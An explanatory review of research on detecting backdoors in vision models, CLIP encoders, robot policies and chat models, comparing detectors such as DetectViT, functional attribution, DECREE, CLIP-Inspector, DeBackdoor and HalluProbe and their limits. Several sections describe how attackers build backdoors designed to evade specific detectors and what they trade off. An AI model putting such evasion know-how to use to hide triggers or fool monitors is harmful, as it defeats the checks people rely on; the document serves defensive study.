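If the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, 0.135% should lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. Huang and colleagues therefore predict that under 0.15% of clean images will exceed a given threshold. With two scores, at most about 0.3% should exceed at least one threshold. The measured rates were 1.58% for BadViT, 5.94% for TrojViT, 0.17% for BadCLIP and 3.00% for BadVision. With 64 photographs of food as the calibration set, the rate for TrojViT was 20.33%.

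The shape of the curve doesn't seem to be the problem, since Huang and colleagues found that between 99.1% and 99.8% of the clean test images' scores lay within three standard deviations of the mean, close to the 99.7% that a bell curve predicts. But they measured this from the test images' own mean. A defender using DetectViT has the mean of the calibration images, and pictures of food may score lower than the pictures people upload.

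As an invented example, suppose the food photographs have an average consistency of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the threshold is 0.91. If ordinary uploads average 0.88 with the same standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, and DetectViT flags 6.7% of them even though both sets of scores are normally distributed.

Using the 99th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the three-sigma rule gave false positive rates between 0.5% and 6.3%, which fits the same explanation. The percentile assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

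The most impressive result in the comparison, DetectViT's 0.17% on BadCLIP, also depends on the calibration set. It came from calibrating on 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With 128 images from each of six other collections, the rate was between 2.65% and 8.52%. Users need some clean images from their own task to tell in advance which collection will work best, and if they have those, they should calibrate on them instead. True positive rates varied much less and were at least 88% for every attack and collection.

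### Attackers who prepare for the detector

Huang and colleagues also built versions of the attacks meant to evade one or both scores. The last column gives performance on clean images, first for the ordinary backdoored model and then for the evasive one.

| Attack | Score it was meant to evade | Triggered images flagged | Attack success rate | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Consistency | 100% | 99.8% | 83.0%, then 81.7% |
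| BadViT | Both | 100% | 100% | 83.0%, then 40.7% |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100% | 99.96% | 61.4%, then 61.1% |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.3% | 14.9% | 61.4%, then 61.4% |
| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0% | 35% | 85.4, then 85.2 (caption score) |
| BadVision | Both | 0% | 11% | 85.4, then 83.0 (caption score) |

They conclude that the two scores are "unavoidable fingerprints of ViT backdoors", which an attacker cannot suppress without destroying the attack. BadViT supports this conclusion, since even the version designed to evade both scores was still detected, and it lost half of its clean accuracy, which any buyer would notice.

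BadVision's results do not support judging a single image by its internal signals. Against the version of the attack that succeeded 35% of the time, DetectViT flagged none of the 2,000 test images, clean or triggered. The model's captions for clean images were almost as good as before, so ordinary testing wouldn't expose the backdoor either. The test counts any caption that mentions an aeroplane as a success, so a few successes may have been photographs of real aeroplanes, but these are unlikely to make up 35% of the images.

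A success rate of 35% is much worse for the attacker than 99%, but whether the attack is destroyed depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one success and can send three pictures would succeed about 73% of the time if the attempts were independent. Huang and colleagues also report only one result for each version, and a detector's designers have less reason to keep trying to evade it than a real attacker does. The results better support the claim that evading detection made attacks less successful in these tests, by amounts that varied a lot between attacks.

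TrojViT's results didn't change at all, for the reason already given: altering the classification head doesn't affect attention.

### Can trusted images explain the answer?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids reading features, partly because attackers can disguise them. Mechanistic anomaly detection means detecting when a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. The paper uses backdoors as a test case because nobody can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively on their own.

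One method slightly perturbs the model's weights many times and checks which images' predictions change together. If a perturbation damages the part of the network that recognises the numerals on speed-limit signs, the network's confidence drops for all genuine speed-limit signs at once. A stop sign with a yellow Post-it, which the network also classifies as a speed-limit sign, is unaffected because that classification relied on the yellow square.

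The steps are:

1. Record the class that the model predicts for every trusted image and every image under test.
2. Take a long series of small random steps away from the trained weights. Gradients on a separate batch of trusted images guide the steps, and a pull towards the original weights keeps them close.
3. After each step, measure the loss of every image against the class recorded at the start. This gives each image a trace, a list of losses that rise as the model becomes less sure of its first answer.
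4. Correlate the trace of the image under test with the trace of each trusted image.
5. Average the correlations. A low average means that the trusted images don't explain the answer.

In symbols, with n trusted images and ℓ for a trace, the score of image x is

Score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

One variant averages within each class and uses the highest class average, because a genuine speed-limit sign only needs to behave like other speed-limit signs.

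In an invented example with four perturbations, a trusted speed-limit sign has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a new genuine one has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The two sets of losses have a correlation of exactly 1, although the new sign's are twice as large. The stop sign with a Post-it has losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and their correlation with the trusted sign's losses is 0.

Keenan and colleagues attribute the separation to the fact that a backdoor must stay hidden. If it used the same directions in weight space as ordinary recognition, it would disturb clean predictions and testing would expose it. It should therefore lie mostly in directions that hardly affect predictions on clean images. They checked this in a network small enough to analyse fully, with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) for clean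 images, and 1,605 for triggered images. The network narrowly met their mathematical condition for detection, with a value of 1.15 for a quantity that must exceed 1.

### What functional attribution needs, and how well it works

This method requires full access to the model, because the defender has to change the weights and compute gradients, and it also requires trusted images. The CIFAR-10 tests used 2,500 for comparison and another 2,500 to guide the perturbations, although cutting the comparison set to 50 still gave an AUC of 0.988 on one attack. Keeping the comparison set clean matters more than making it large, since the AUC of the class-by-class variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the comparison images carried the same trigger as the images under test.

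Keenan and colleagues tested it on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image models, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They report a defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A detector that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 85% scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925, while doing nothing scores 0.5. At a 5% poisoning rate, their best variant averaged 0.93 and the next best method averaged 0.83.

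That next best method was STRIP, which uses only the model's predictions. The image tests didn't include the feature-based detectors that the paper discusses, so the result is no evidence that functional attribution beats detectors that use internal features. They also left out the simple patch attack from *BadNets*, whose published success rates Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce.

Each detector used the threshold that maximised its rating, which makes the comparison fair, but choosing it requires knowing which images carry triggers. When attackers had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings dropped to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop may come from the rating itself, because even a perfect detector can't score above 0.6 if a backdoor works only 20% of the time.

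The tests on language models do include feature-based detectors. One model had a backdoor built to escape detectors that read activations. Four such detectors had AUCs between 0.37 and 0.91 on it, while functional attribution had an AUC of 1.00. But that backdoor was not designed to escape functional attribution, and Keenan and colleagues don't report an attack that was. DetectViT, by contrast, was tested against an attack designed to escape it.

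Functional attribution also reacts to unusual inputs in models without backdoors. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, a version that compares many test images at once detected four kinds of adversarial example with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.98. Unlike DetectViT, it may help distinguish triggered images from other unusual inputs. Keenan and colleagues mapped images in a backdoored model by how strongly their traces correlated, and triggered images, adversarial images and photographs from an unrelated dataset formed separate groups. This evidence comes from one map of one model.

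Keenan and colleagues' method took about 0.12 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. That was measured on a batch of 12,000 images that shared the same 2,000 perturbations, so an image that arrives alone would take longer. They suggest screening every image with a feature-based monitor that needs little compute and using their method only on suspicious ones.

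### Watching a robot's internal signals

The problem is harder for robots. A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, so there is no label to check. Each movement in a malicious sequence may look reasonable, even when the robot is reaching for the wrong object.

*TMT* (2026), published in October, monitors the policy's internal representations while the robot works. One part learns what the tokens entering the main network normally look like, given the tokens from the previous step. The other learns how they normally change from one layer to the next. If H_ℓ is the table of tokens at layer ℓ, it predicts

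Δ_ℓ = (H_ℓ₊₁ − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

from H_ℓ, where σ_ℓ is a scaling constant, and scores the tokens with the largest prediction errors. An alarm from either part counts. The defender needs runs without triggers and a view of the internal tokens, but doesn't have to change the policy or know how its supplier trained it.

The main tests fitted the detector on three simulated tasks and used it on seven others. Detection and false alarm rates are per run, where a run covers one task from start to finish.

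| Attack | What the robot does | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Fails at the task | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | Opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

DeDe, adapted for robots, detected at most 2% of the runs in any of these tests. When TMT could learn from all the tasks beforehand, its detection rate for GoBA rose to 95.4% and its false alarm rate fell to 0.6%, so unfamiliar but harmless tasks account for much of the difficulty.

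Looking deeper into the network helped most on those unfamiliar tasks. For DropVLA, monitoring the input tokens alone detected every triggered run on familiar tasks but only 15.2% on new ones. Monitoring the changes between layers detected 72% on familiar tasks and 73.6% on new ones. However, TMT chooses which pair of layers to monitor after it has flagged and confirmed an attack on a familiar task, so these rates apply to a defender who has already been attacked once. Alarms for DropVLA also came an average of 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared, which may be too late to prevent injury if the robot is holding a knife.

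On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. RND, a much older anomaly detector, matched this result, and in this test it used only the robot's state and nothing from inside the policy.

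## Deciding whether a whole model contains a backdoor

A city that buys a sign recogniser wants to know whether it contains a backdoor before installing it. Nobody has yet shown the model a trigger, such as a Post-it on a sign, so the city has only clean photographs to test, and a detector that judges single images has nothing to detect. The city has to experiment with the model to look for evidence of a trigger.

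Most methods for deciding whether a model contains a backdoor use trigger inversion. They search for a pattern that would work as a trigger, then check whether it was suspiciously easy to find. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that later papers use as a baseline, searches separately for each class. A pattern usually has to cover much of the picture to make a clean model classify every sign as a speed limit. If a small yellow square is enough for "speed limit" while every other class needs a large pattern, the model probably has a backdoor.

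### DECREE: the smallest pattern that makes embeddings alike

An encoder has no classes to search through, but a buyer could build a classifier on it and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed how this can fail in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the digit 1 from a collection of house numbers as the target. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in a house-number classifier built on the encoder, but not in two others, one for traffic signs and one for animals and vehicles, because their training data didn't contain the target. A buyer would therefore have to guess the attacker's target to choose training data that would reveal the backdoor.

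DECREE detects backdoors from an encoder's embeddings. A backdoored encoder gives all triggered images nearly the same embedding. In one such encoder, the embeddings of 1,024 random photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.24, which rose to 0.99 when every photograph carried the trigger. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that makes the embeddings of unrelated images similar, which doesn't require knowing the attacker's target.

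The search adjusts a pattern t and a mask m, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt

so the original pixel stays where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. With E for the encoder, DECREE solves

minimize ‖m‖₁ subject to: average of cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and the average runs over pairs of images p and q in a batch.

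DECREE divides the final ‖m‖₁ by the largest possible sum of an input's pixel values and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values of at most 1 each, so DECREE flags the encoder if the mask sums to less than 307, about 30% of the image's 1,024 pixels. When the real trigger was a white square of 100 pixels, the recovered masks summed to 114 on average, giving a score of 0.037.

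The only internal feature DECREE uses is the embedding, but the buyer still needs full access because DECREE uses gradients to improve the pattern. It also needs some unlabelled images, which can come from a different collection than the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images, although 50 gave almost the same score. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds.

DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones, a true positive rate of 99.1% and a false positive rate of 1.8%. The three it missed were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions about the word "one". Different captions have different embeddings, so the backdoor did not draw the triggered images to a single point.

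The backdoors in this test suited DECREE. Every trigger was a patch, and where the target was a picture, Feng and colleagues kept only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. DECREE missed CTRL, the attack that hides its trigger in an image's frequencies, and SSLBackdoor, an attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time. Both scored about 0.23.

An attacker who knows about DECREE can train the encoder to keep triggered embeddings apart. A mild version of this attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, but DECREE still caught it because its score of 0.084 was below the threshold of 0.1. A stronger version escaped with a score of 0.14, but its success rate was only 69.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't easily have both a high success rate and a high score. But the score crosses 0.1 somewhere between these two settings, so an attack of intermediate strength could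 probably escape with a success rate above 70%. DRUPE, an attack from 2024, spreads out triggered embeddings in a similar way, but these tests don't cover it.

### When the encoder is innocent

A backdoor can also lie in the classification head, which turns features into a label. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) uses one detector for backdoors in the features and another for backdoors in the head. The first checks whether an image's features are unusual for every class. The second trains a new head on the features of clean images and checks whether it gives the same label as the supplied head. An image is suspect if it fails either check.

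The two checks caught different backdoors. When the trigger was a white square on traffic signs, the feature check missed 99.9% of triggered images and the comparison of heads missed 3.8%. When the trigger required both a box and a circle, the feature check missed 0.1% and the comparison of heads missed 94.3%.

Running both checks lowered accuracy when clean images were scarce. Fu and colleagues had nine clean images per person for one face recogniser, and its accuracy fell from 97.7% to 88%. The checks also work on one image at a time, so they can't help a buyer who has never seen an image containing the trigger.

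*CLIP-Inspector* is designed to detect backdoors hidden in CLIP's trained prompts. It is meant for a company that hires a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes through prompt tuning. The provider leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network, which takes the image's embedding and produces part of the text prompt for each class, as vectors instead of words.

A dishonest provider can train the small network to respond to a faint trigger. The trigger barely moves the image's embedding, but the network turns that shift into a large change in the prompts, which brings the attacker's prompt closest to the image. A scan of the image encoder can't reveal this, because the encoder is the one OpenAI released. The company could confirm that every weight matches, and DECREE would give the encoder the same score as the clean public model.

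CLIP-Inspector runs its search through the complete classifier. For each class c, it looks for a perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than 4/255 of the full range and makes the average of

s_c(x + δ) − max s_k(x + δ), over all k other than c

as large as possible. Here s_k is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class k. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects and takes about 32 gradient steps per class. CLIP-Inspector then measures how often δ produces class c on other photographs and how far the search got. It combines the two measurements into a score for each class, and flags the model if one class is at least two standard deviations above the average.

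The CLIP-Inspector paper reports 94% accuracy on 50 models. The method detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the 10 clean ones. Its AUC on the same models was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which favours small, strong patches and is poorly suited to detecting a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

Ten clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate, and the threshold of two standard deviations looks low. If the scores of 50 classes followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed that threshold about two times in three. The real scores evidently exceed it less often. The tests also searched at most 50 classes per model and always included the attacker's target. An auditor who didn't know the target would have to search every class. At the reported speed of under an hour for 50 classes, searching a model with 1,000 classes would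 take up to 20 hours.

A search for the trigger tends to find close copies of it, but an attacker can make the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. In the paper's test, this reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 64%, and the paper counts 8 of 10 such models as detected. It excludes one model from that count because the recovered trigger worked less than half the time. The same rule would also exclude a texture classifier, which would reduce the count to 7.

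### Removing what a class normally looks like

Trigger inversion depends on one class standing out, but a class can stand out without a backdoor. If stop signs are the only red octagons, a clean model may be unusually confident about them, and a search could give "stop" an extreme score. That might cause a false alarm or, in a backdoored model, hide the real target, because it would no longer be the only unusual class.

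In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) remove each class's ordinary features from the search. In an invented example, a linear model has four features: an octagon, digits, a triangle and a yellow square. For each class, the detector searches for the feature vector of length 1 that gives that class its highest score.

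| Class | Weights on the four features | Highest score | Highest score without the class's ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Speed limit | 0, 3, 0, 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Warning | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 4 | 0 |

The highest score a class can reach equals the length of its weight vector, which for "speed limit" is √(3² + 4²) = 5. "Stop" also reaches 5, so neither class stands out. If the vector being scored must be at right angles to the class's ordinary features, "stop" and "warning" drop to zero, while "speed limit" still scores 4 from the yellow square.

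The features that identify a class aren't labelled in a real network, so Yang and colleagues use a few clean images, usually 10 per class, to learn a mask over the features in the last convolutional layer. They choose the mask so that the network recognises the class from the selected features but not from the rest. An existing detector then runs its usual search with an added penalty. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the features of the image the detector is building and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero.

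They added this penalty to several detectors, including Neural Cleanse, MMBD and PT-RED. MMBD searches for an input that maximizes the gap between one class's score and the next highest. PT-RED searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify images of one class as another. The table averages the detectors' results on CIFAR-10 over 11 attacks, each of which makes the model misclassify images of one class as one other class. A detection counts only if the detector also names the target class.

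| Detector | Clean images per class, without and with penalty | Backdoored models detected, without and with penalty | Clean models flagged, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBD | 0, 10 | 27%, 70% | 14%, 4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 10, 10 | 43%, 59% | 28%, 30% |
| PT-RED | 100, 100 | 56%, 63% | 38%, 28% |

These attacks used the minimum poison needed for a working backdoor, which makes them hard to detect. MMBD improved most, but part of the gain may come from the clean images, which the original method doesn't use. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED used the same number of images in both versions, so their smaller gains are better evidence that reading internal features helps.

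Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat the method with a trigger made from the target class's own features, blending pieces of a dog's face into other pictures with "dog" as the target. MMBD with the penalty still detected 90% of these backdoors at the strongest blend. This is surprising because the triggered images overlapped with ordinary dog features almost as much as clean dog pictures did (0.64 against 0.67). The overlap measure covers only the masked features, so the network may have learned something about the trigger that lies outside the mask.

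### Searching with outputs alone

CLIP-Inspector needs only class scores and gradients, not internal features. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need gradients either. It is designed for a buyer who can run the model and see a probability for each class, but can't look inside it.

There are far too many possible triggers to guess blindly, so DeBackdoor uses the probabilities to tell whether a guess is getting warmer. The attack success rate is no use for this, because a slightly better trigger usually doesn't change any labels. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

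cASR = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, the average runs over a batch of clean images, and λ controls the smoothing. Take λ = 10. If a new patch raises the probability of "speed limit" from 0.30 to 0.40 while "stop" falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the label is still "stop". But d rises from −0.3 to −0.1, and that image's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.27, so the search knows the patch is an improvement.

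The search is a form of simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes small random changes, keeping those that raise cASR. Early on it also accepts many changes that lower cASR, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre trigger, and it accepts fewer of them as it proceeds. The buyer has to specify the kind of trigger in advance, such as a patch, a blend or a warping of the image. Popovic and colleagues typically used 10,000 steps and 32 clean images, or at least 320,000 runs of the model per class. This took about a minute on a data-centre GPU but would be expensive through a paid service.

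DeBackdoor can be compared with FreeEagle, which uses feature access to look for anomalies in a model's intermediate representations. Both methods were tested against patches, blends and colour filters on four datasets, with attacks on every class or on just one. Across the 24 combinations, the average true positive rate was 96% for DeBackdoor and 84% for FreeEagle, and the average false positive rates were 1% and 4%. The datasets, networks and attack settings match, but the individual models may differ because Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for other methods from FreeEagle's paper.

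Internal features may still be useful despite this result. DeBackdoor had a suitable template for every trigger in the comparison, while FreeEagle works from artificial representations and doesn't need clean images. Popovic and colleagues write that access to a model's internals is fundamentally helpful, and they attribute their method's advantage to the assumptions that the other methods make about backdoors.

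### Making a chat model hallucinate

A model that answers in sentences has no short list of classes to search, so *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests for a general bias toward the attacker's chosen output. For example, suppose an attacker trains a chat model to write "dog" instead of "person" whenever an image carries the trigger. The training also makes the model slightly more likely to write "dog" in general. The image's content normally masks this bias, so HalluProbe weakens the visual signal to expose it.

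It adds heavy noise to a clean photograph and compares the model's scores for each possible next word, called logits, with and without the noise. It then picks words by the combined score

2 × (score with noise) − (score without noise)

Suppose the photograph shows a skier. Without noise, "skier" scores 8 and "dog" scores 2. With noise, they score 5 and 4. The combined scores are 2 for "skier" and 6 for "dog", so the model describes a dog on skis. Visual contrastive decoding, an existing technique, favours the clear picture instead and produces a more faithful description. HalluProbe keeps the words that appear only in the hallucinated version.

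It repeats this for 100 photographs, then scores the model by subtracting the second most common leftover word's share from the most common word's share. A clean model should hallucinate different things in different pictures, so no word should be much more common than the next. If "dog" makes up 60 of 1,000 leftover words and the second most common word makes up 20, the score is 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.023. Guo and colleagues set that threshold using a separate group of LLaVA models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored.

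The tests covered six attacks on three chat models, with 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies in each case. BYE and TCAP, which use attention weights, ran on the same copies.

| Detector | What it reads | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluProbe | Logits | 94% | 7% |
| BYE | Attention weights | 80% | 11% |
| TCAP | Attention weights | 61% | 15% |

BYE and TCAP have access to more information than HalluProbe, but they were built to find poisoned examples in training data. Guo and colleagues adapted them by converting their signals into one score per model. The comparison shows that HalluProbe works well without internal features, but it is a weak test of how well attention weights could work in a detector designed for whole models.

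Guo and colleagues also tested HalluProbe mainly on attacks in which the trigger replaces one word with another. Changing the pair of words made little difference to detection. They didn't test attacks that leave the training captions correct, and they suggest that checking individual inputs may work better against those.

### Does the buyer need internal features?

| Method | What it examines | What it needs from the model | Images |
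|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Encoder | Embeddings and gradients | 1,000 unlabelled |
| CLIP-Inspector | Prompt-tuned classifier | Class scores and gradients | 1,000 unlabelled |
| MMBD with penalty | Classifier | Class scores, late-layer features and gradients | 10 per class |
| DeBackdoor | Classifier | Class probabilities | 32 clean |
| HalluProbe | Chat model | Logits and control over word choice | 100 clean |

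For classifiers and chat models, a defender can detect many backdoors without internal features. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that features make the search more sensitive, which matters most when the backdoor is subtle. However, all of these methods need more than the model's final answer. HalluProbe wouldn't work on a chat service that returns only text, and a classifier that returns only labels wouldn't provide the probabilities that guide DeBackdoor's search.

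An encoder on its own is different, because its embedding is its output. DECREE needs gradients to search efficiently, but its objective involves only embeddings. A customer of an embedding service could in principle replace the gradients with a search like DeBackdoor's. At Jina AI's limit of 100 requests a minute, a search of 10,000 steps with 32 images per step would take about 53 hours if each request contained one image. None of these papers tests that combination, and a search over embeddings might need many more steps.

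### A clean model with its own trigger

All these searches can find a pattern that nobody planted. DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.0 for patch triggers on photographs and traffic signs, but only 0.9 on handwritten digits. Some of the digit patches were 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, which is large enough to redraw the digit. In clean models, the search often placed its patch in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Whenever it identified the wrong target class in a backdoored model, that class was 8, because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

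Limiting the patch size would help with the digits, but not with every natural shortcut. Huang and colleagues optimised their birthday-cake pattern to cover only a small part of the picture, so DECREE might well flag a model that responds to it.

Yang and colleagues' penalty should remove a shortcut that shows up in the clean images. If a model associates foliage with stop signs and the ten clean images show stop signs in front of trees, the mask can include foliage among the ordinary features. A shortcut learned from a few hundred unusual pictures in a collection of millions is unlikely to appear in ten clean images, so the penalty would miss it and it would look like a backdoor. HalluProbe may have a similar weakness. A chat model with no backdoor, trained on a collection full of dogs, might also detect dogs in noisy pictures, and Guo and colleagues don't report testing such a model.

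Popovic and colleagues count any pattern that reliably controls the model as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. By that rule, the city should either reject such a sign recogniser or repair it. When *CLIP-Inspector* retrained backdoored models on correctly labelled images containing the recovered trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%. It fell only to 53% when a random pattern was used instead of the recovered trigger.

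An auditor needs more than a working trigger pattern to decide whether the supplier planted a backdoor. Comparing the model with clean models trained on similar data could help. In three of the four datasets that Popovic and colleagues examined, searches on clean models tended to end at the same class, which suggests that the weakness comes from the data rather than from any one supplier. If the suspect model is vulnerable at a class where the clean models aren't, an attack is more likely, though an unusual batch of training images could have the same effect. Even a deliberate trigger may be harmless, since some owners plant one as a watermark to prove that a model is theirs, and DeBackdoor can't distinguish a watermark from a backdoor.

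## Whether a backdoor must leave a trace in the features

A detector may miss a backdoor because it is too weak, or because the backdoor left nothing in the features that any detector could have found.

There is a simple argument that a working backdoor always leaves a trace in the features. If sticking a Post-it on a stop sign changes a network's answer from "stop" to "speed limit", some of the numbers computed along the way must have changed too, because the last layer performs a fixed calculation and would give the same answer if it received the same numbers. This holds wherever the attacker put the backdoor. Even a backdoor in the classification head works only if the Post-it changes the embedding, because the embedding is the head's only input.

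The argument is correct, but it relies on comparing two photographs of the same sign, one with the Post-it and one without, and a defender usually has only one of them. Ordinary variation, such as snow on the sign, also changes the features. The defender can use the difference made by the Post-it only if it is large compared with ordinary variation, they know where to look for it, and they can compute it in a reasonable time, none of which the argument guarantees.

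Suppose that the 768 numbers in an embedding vary independently on clean images, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trigger moves every number by 0.2, some up and some down, in a fixed pattern. This shift is too small to make any single number look odd. The embedding's distance from the average doesn't reveal much either, because it is about 27.7 for a clean image and 28.3 for a triggered one, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 among clean images.

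Someone who knows the pattern can flip the signs of the 768 numbers to match it and add them up. The trigger moves this total by 154, which is 5.5 times its standard deviation on clean images. A later layer could easily respond to a shift that large. But there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible patterns, or about 10²³¹, so a defender with one image can't try them all. A trainer with many poisoned images might find the pattern with the spectral method, which looks for a direction those images share.

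### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Even a large and obvious difference doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every altered picture was still correctly labelled as a cat. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a detector would need some basis for classing it as a backdoor rather than an ordinary feature of the cat pictures.

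An attacker may not need to alter the data. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary photograph can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and antlers make models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature. Older statistical methods for removing planted data points rely on knowing how the clean data are distributed, for example that they follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

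Every defence therefore assumes something, whether or not its designers say so. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions.

| What the defence assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images separate in the network's features | Attacks designed to keep them together |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The hat |
| Poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
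| Features shared by many clean images are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets, where useful features may occur in only a few images |

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and their successors all depend on the first assumption. Attackers who know this have weakened the separation in practice. Doing so can make an attack less effective, and the one that evaded DetectViT then succeeded only 35% of the time.

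### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. By a feature they mean any yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat, and not a number inside the network. Let g(k) be the average margin by which a model favours the labelled class on images with the feature, after training on exactly k other images that have it. The strength of the feature is

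s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the margin on stop signs that have a yellow square and are labelled "speed limit" is 1.0 after training on 10 such images and 1.3 after training on 11. The strength at k = 10 is then 0.3. For a weak feature like grass, one more image would barely change the margin.

This assumption is usefully tied to the attack's success. The trigger fails if the model trains on none of the poisoned images and works if it trains on all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for choosing between them.

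To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, each on a random subset of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much every training image affected every prediction. In seven of the eight attacks they tested, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, which put wrong labels on 5% of the training set, the AUC was 0.609.

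The assumption failed because a random half of that training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough for the networks to learn the backdoor so thoroughly that one more made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore essentially zero. The margin must rise steeply at some number of poisoned images, but the method works only if that number is close to the number in its random subsets. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.993. They diagnosed the problem by looking at images they already knew were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train thousands of networks for each.

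With the smaller subsets, their complete defence worked well on this attack. A new network trained on the filtered data classified 83.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with 12.9% without any defence. Activation clustering left the figure at 12.9%, and their own implementation of spectral signatures raised it only to 13.6%. A rival method, which assumes that training on poisoned images doesn't help a network classify clean ones, reached 85.8%. The poisoned images therefore left a trace, but the two successful methods don't look for outliers in the network's features, and the two feature-based methods could not find it.

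### Four detectors with more and more information

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, ask whether any detector could work against every attack. In their model, clean training examples come from a distribution P₀, and an attacker replaces a share γ of them with examples from another distribution, P_b. The attack takes place with probability 1/2, and the detector has to decide whether it did, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

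They compare four detectors:

| Detector | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some extra clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some extra clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact distribution of clean data |
| Type 3 | The training data, the clean distribution and the attacker's distribution |

Each detector can do anything that the one above it can do, because someone with the training data can train the model, and someone who knows the clean distribution can draw clean examples from it. A defender who reads internal features is a Type 0 detector, because those features all come from the trained model. Any limit on Type 2 detectors therefore also applies to detectors that read features.

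Even Type 3 has a limit, which depends on the total variation distance between the distributions. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. With N training examples, Pichler and colleagues show that

error ≥ ½ − ½ TV(P₀ᴺ, P₁ᴺ) ≥ ½ − (γN/2) TV(P₀, P_b)

where P₁ is the mixture of clean and poisoned examples and the superscript N means N independent draws. The best possible Type 3 detector achieves the first bound exactly. If 1% of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the distance between P₀ and P_b is 0.02, the error is at least 0.5 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.4. Knowing everything about the attack hardly helps, because the poisoned examples are too similar to clean ones.

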